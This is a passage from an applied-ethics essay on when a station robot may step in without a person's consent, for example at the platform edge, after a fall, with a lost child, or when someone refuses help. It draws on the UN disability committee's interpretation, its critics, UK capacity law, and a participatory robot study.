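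The committee wants *supported decision-making* instead. A person might choose a trusted friend to help her decide, or use a method of communication that few people understand. She may also refuse the support. If people still can't work out what an adult wants after significant efforts, they should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than their own view of her best interests.

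This would end *substitute decision-making*, which the committee originally defined by three features. The system removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone other than that person can appoint the substitute; and the substitute decides based on the person's objective best interests. The 2014 text joined these features with "and", but a corrigendum to the general comment changed this to "or", so any one of them is now enough.

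According to the National Elf Service's *Disability rights, mental health treatment and the United Nations* (2019), the committee believes the United Kingdom must repeal legislation, including the Mental Capacity Act, that allows involuntary treatment and detention on the basis of impairment. The committee has not softened its position since. In 2025, it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and all substituted decision-making, as recorded in a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

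### Delirium, dementia and emergencies

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum makes the main clinical objection in *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*. He argues that the committee's reading would require doctors to respect a refusal of life-saving treatment for pneumonia from any patient able to say "no", even one who was delirious or had dementia.

De Sabbata (2020) reports in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* that critics also mention coma. Coma is a weaker example because a comatose patient expresses no wish, so the committee would have doctors act on the best interpretation of what she wants, which will often be treatment. The delirious patient is a harder case because he does express a wish, and he may be appalled by it when he recovers.

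Scholten and Gather (2017), in *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention*, argue that following a person's wishes at a given moment may not respect that person's autonomy, which they take to be the ability to live by one's own conception of the good. Someone who refuses treatment during a severe psychotic episode may be running a risk he would never accept when well. Scholten and Gather also warn that supported decision-making can worsen undue influence, since a supporter may steer a decision that then counts as the person's own.

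Others dispute the committee's reading of the treaty. Finnerty and Laing (2022), in *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, cite an Essex Autonomy Project report, which points out that the convention doesn't state that substitute decision-making should be abolished. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* reports that the Human Rights Committee and other UN bodies also disagree with the committee. Appelbaum opposes the committee's interpretation but concedes that it seems to be what the drafters intended.

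De Sabbata replies that the old model also has serious faults. A person with dementia may seem lost one day and clear the next. She may be able to explain what she wants once somebody moves her to a quieter room or uses simpler words. An assessor who meets her on a bad day in a noisy ward can easily misjudge her. This criticism applies especially to a station robot, which meets everyone in a noisy hall for half a minute.

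People who have been psychiatric patients also defend the convention. In a later editorial, Appelbaum suggested that governments ignore the convention where it conflicts with "a commonsense approach". In an open letter, ENUSP (2019), a European network of users and survivors of psychiatry, called this an attack on hard-won rights.

The critics seem right about the delirious patient. If he refuses antibiotics because he thinks they are poison, letting him die does little for his freedom. But the committee is right that support should come first and that assessors are often overconfident. Scholten and Gather propose a model that combines support with an assessment of competence. Irish law also draws on both positions. According to Finnerty and Laing, it requires anyone who intervenes to give effect to the person's past and present will and preferences, as far as they can reasonably be ascertained,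 and to act for the person's benefit. They note that nobody yet knows how courts will resolve a conflict between these duties.

The dispute matters less at the platform edge than in a hospital. The committee demands respect for disabled people's autonomy "including in crisis situations", but its complaint is about taking decisions away from people because they are disabled. A robot that briefly blocks anyone who doesn't react to a warning takes away nobody's legal capacity and treats all passengers alike. The general comment doesn't discuss such a case, so the committee might still object, but its reasoning gives no clear grounds for doing so.

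### Children

If the robot finds a six-year-old alone near the edge, it needs less justification to step in. She may not understand what a train can do to her. Protecting her now preserves choices she can make later, and the restriction ends as she grows up. A parent usually has the authority to decide for her, so the robot only has to keep her safe until that parent arrives.

The UN committee accepts much of this. Under Article 7 of the convention, a disabled child's best interests must be "a primary consideration", but the committee rejects a best-interests standard for adults. Finnerty and Laing report that in the 1990s the Scottish Law Commission similarly declined to extend the standard from child law to adults with conditions such as dementia, because it thought it wrong to equate children with people who had once had full mental powers.

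Two further principles limit when being a child justifies overruling someone. Children have *evolving capacities*, so the case for overruling them weakens as they mature. A fifteen-year-old who says she is meeting a friend on platform 2 has probably said enough, while a six-year-old who says the same may need an adult to check. Children also have a right to be heard, and adults must give their views due weight according to age and maturity. Even if the robot won't let the six-year-old wander off, it can ask whom she wants it to call and where she would like to wait. The committee adds that states must respect the will and preferences of disabled children on an equal basis with those of other children.

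The apparent child may still be the thirty-five-year-old commuter, so the robot's first step should be acceptable either way. It could reasonably ask a child or an adult, "Are you looking for someone?" or warn either of them about a train. Refusing her a ticket or holding her until a guard arrives would be defensible only if she were a child, and her height isn't enough evidence of that. The Home Office and OpenAI treat people of uncertain age as children, but that approach can't justify detaining her when a guard could check her ID.

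Even when the person really is a child, people may not want a robot to take charge. In *Aligning Robot's Behaviours and Users' Perceptions Through Participatory Prototyping*, Carreno-Medrano, Tian and colleagues (2021) had 12 staff at an Australian university program Pepper, a humanoid robot. The staff first worked in two groups to design behaviors in a simulator, and both groups happened to include one for a lost child. A month later, 11 of them watched over a video link as the real robot carried out the lost-child behavior with a researcher playing the child, and they revised the program.

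They rated the robot as less trustworthy, less reliable and less likely to succeed after seeing it. They found its movements abrupt and intrusive, and it seemed to follow its script regardless of how the child responded. Some worried that it might upset a child with autism, or that, without something like a uniform, it couldn't show a child that it was safe to talk to. About half of the comments were about the complexity of the situation, while 11% were about the limits of the robot's hardware and the programming tools.

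Only one of the two groups preferred a robot that waits for people to approach. That group decided that no robot should handle a lost child and gave Pepper the job of directing lost adults instead. The other group kept the lost-child role but added pauses and had the robot announce what it would do next. The study included no children.

A robot that only waits could also fail to help a child who is too frightened to approach it. It might do better to keep its distance, call a uniformed staff member and tell her that someone is coming. This approach would address both groups' worries, though nobody in the study tested it.

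### Six conditions for acting without consent

Similar limits appear in the philosophical arguments and the law, but none of these sources lists all six conditions below. The last column applies the conditions to the man on platform 3.

| Condition | Where it comes from | At the platform edge |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and imminent harm | The Act's rule on restraint | The train is seconds away |
| Specific evidence beyond appearance | Section 2(3) of the Act | He is moving toward the track and hasn't reacted to a warning |
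| No time to ask, or no possible answer | Mill's bridge; the duty to try support first | Another question would take too long |
| The least intrusive step | The Act's principles | The robot blocks his way before anyone grabs his arm |
| Reversibility | Feinberg's temporary intervention | He can return to the same spot a moment later |
| Prompt return of control | Soft paternalism; capacity "at the material time" | The robot moves aside once he responds or the train has passed |

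The condition about time also follows from the earlier formula for choosing between acting and asking, which assumed that a short delay does no harm. Let *q* be the chance that the harm happens before the person can answer. As before, *p* is the chance that he wants the help, *b* its benefit, *c* the cost of acting when he doesn't want it, and *a* the cost of being asked. Asking is now worth (1 − q)pb − a, so acting is better when

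qpb + a > (1 − p)c.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the man hasn't noticed the train and would want the robot to stop him. Let b = 1,000, since his life is at stake, and keep c = 6 and a = 1. If the train is so close that q = 0.5, the left side is 151 and the right side is 4.2, so the robot should act. If the train is far off and q = 0.001, the left side is 1.3 and the right side is still 4.2, so the robot should ask.

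The other conditions are still needed alongside the formula. With q = 0.5, acting beats asking whenever *p* is above about 1%. Without the requirement for specific evidence, a robot could put *p* above that threshold because of a stoop or a white cane alone, and would then keep blocking disabled passengers who had seen or heard the train.

### A fall

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman falls on the station stairs near a robot. If she is awake, the robot has time to ask whether she wants help, so it should ask before lifting her or calling anyone.

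If she lies still and doesn't answer, the robot should call staff and an ambulance. She may be unable to reply, so the robot shouldn't treat her silence as a refusal, as it might if it had offered her directions. Calling for help is less intrusive than moving her, which could worsen an injury. It also meets the UN committee's standard, because the best interpretation of her wishes is surely that she would want someone to come. If she then sits up and says she is fine, the robot should pass this on and let her deal with the staff herself.

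### Wandering

People call the walks of those with dementia "wandering," a label that assumes the walks have no purpose. Suppose a woman walks through the station at ten on a winter night in slippers and a thin nightgown, asking for a train that stopped running years ago. This is specific evidence that something is wrong. But she isn't in immediate danger, so the robot has time to talk to her. It can ask where she is going, offer her a warm place to sit and ask whom she would like it to call. If she has already named a contact for such occasions, calling that person follows her own instructions. The robot should call staff if she heads out into the cold, because the danger is then close.

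The conditions for emergencies can't justify a care home locking its doors every night to stop her from leaving, because a standing lock doesn't return control to her promptly. The law also distinguishes such a lock from an emergency. Under the Mental Capacity Act, carers need a court order or formal authorization to deprive someone of her liberty. While they seek a court's decision, they may do so without either only to give life-sustaining treatment or to do something they reasonably believe necessary to prevent a serious deterioration in her condition.

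The scope of that rule changed in June 2026, when the UK Supreme Court overturned its own 2014 judgment on what counts as a deprivation of liberty. 39 Essex Chambers (2026), a set of barristers, explains that a person who lacks the capacity to decide about her care can now give "subjective consent" to confinement. If she does, the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights does not cover her confinement. Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

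The ruling somewhat resembles the UN committee's demand to take seriously what people with impaired capacity want. But carers might mistake resignation for consent, and a robot in the care home could easily make that mistake more likely if it recorded "did not try the door" as agreement.

### A refusal of help

The woman with the cane is in no danger when she declines an escort to platform 6, so none of the conditions for overruling her are met. A harder case is the 80-year-old man who trips, hits his head, bleeds a little, and tells the robot to leave him alone because he has a train to catch.

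His age is no reason for the robot to doubt his judgment, but his head injury is, since it can cause temporary confusion. The robot should tell him that he has hit his head and is bleeding, that a head injury can get worse later, and that someone at the station can look at it. If he can explain in his own words what happened and why he would rather leave, he has shown as much understanding as people would expect from a thirty-year-old with the same cut.

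If the man can't say where he is, or keeps asking what happened, the robot should call someone trained to assess him, such as a paramedic, and stay nearby. It shouldn't hold him unless he is about to walk into traffic or onto the tracks. The committee and its critics would still disagree about what the paramedic may do if the man keeps refusing help. If he understands the risk and still wants to go, the robot should tell him the platform number and let him catch his train.
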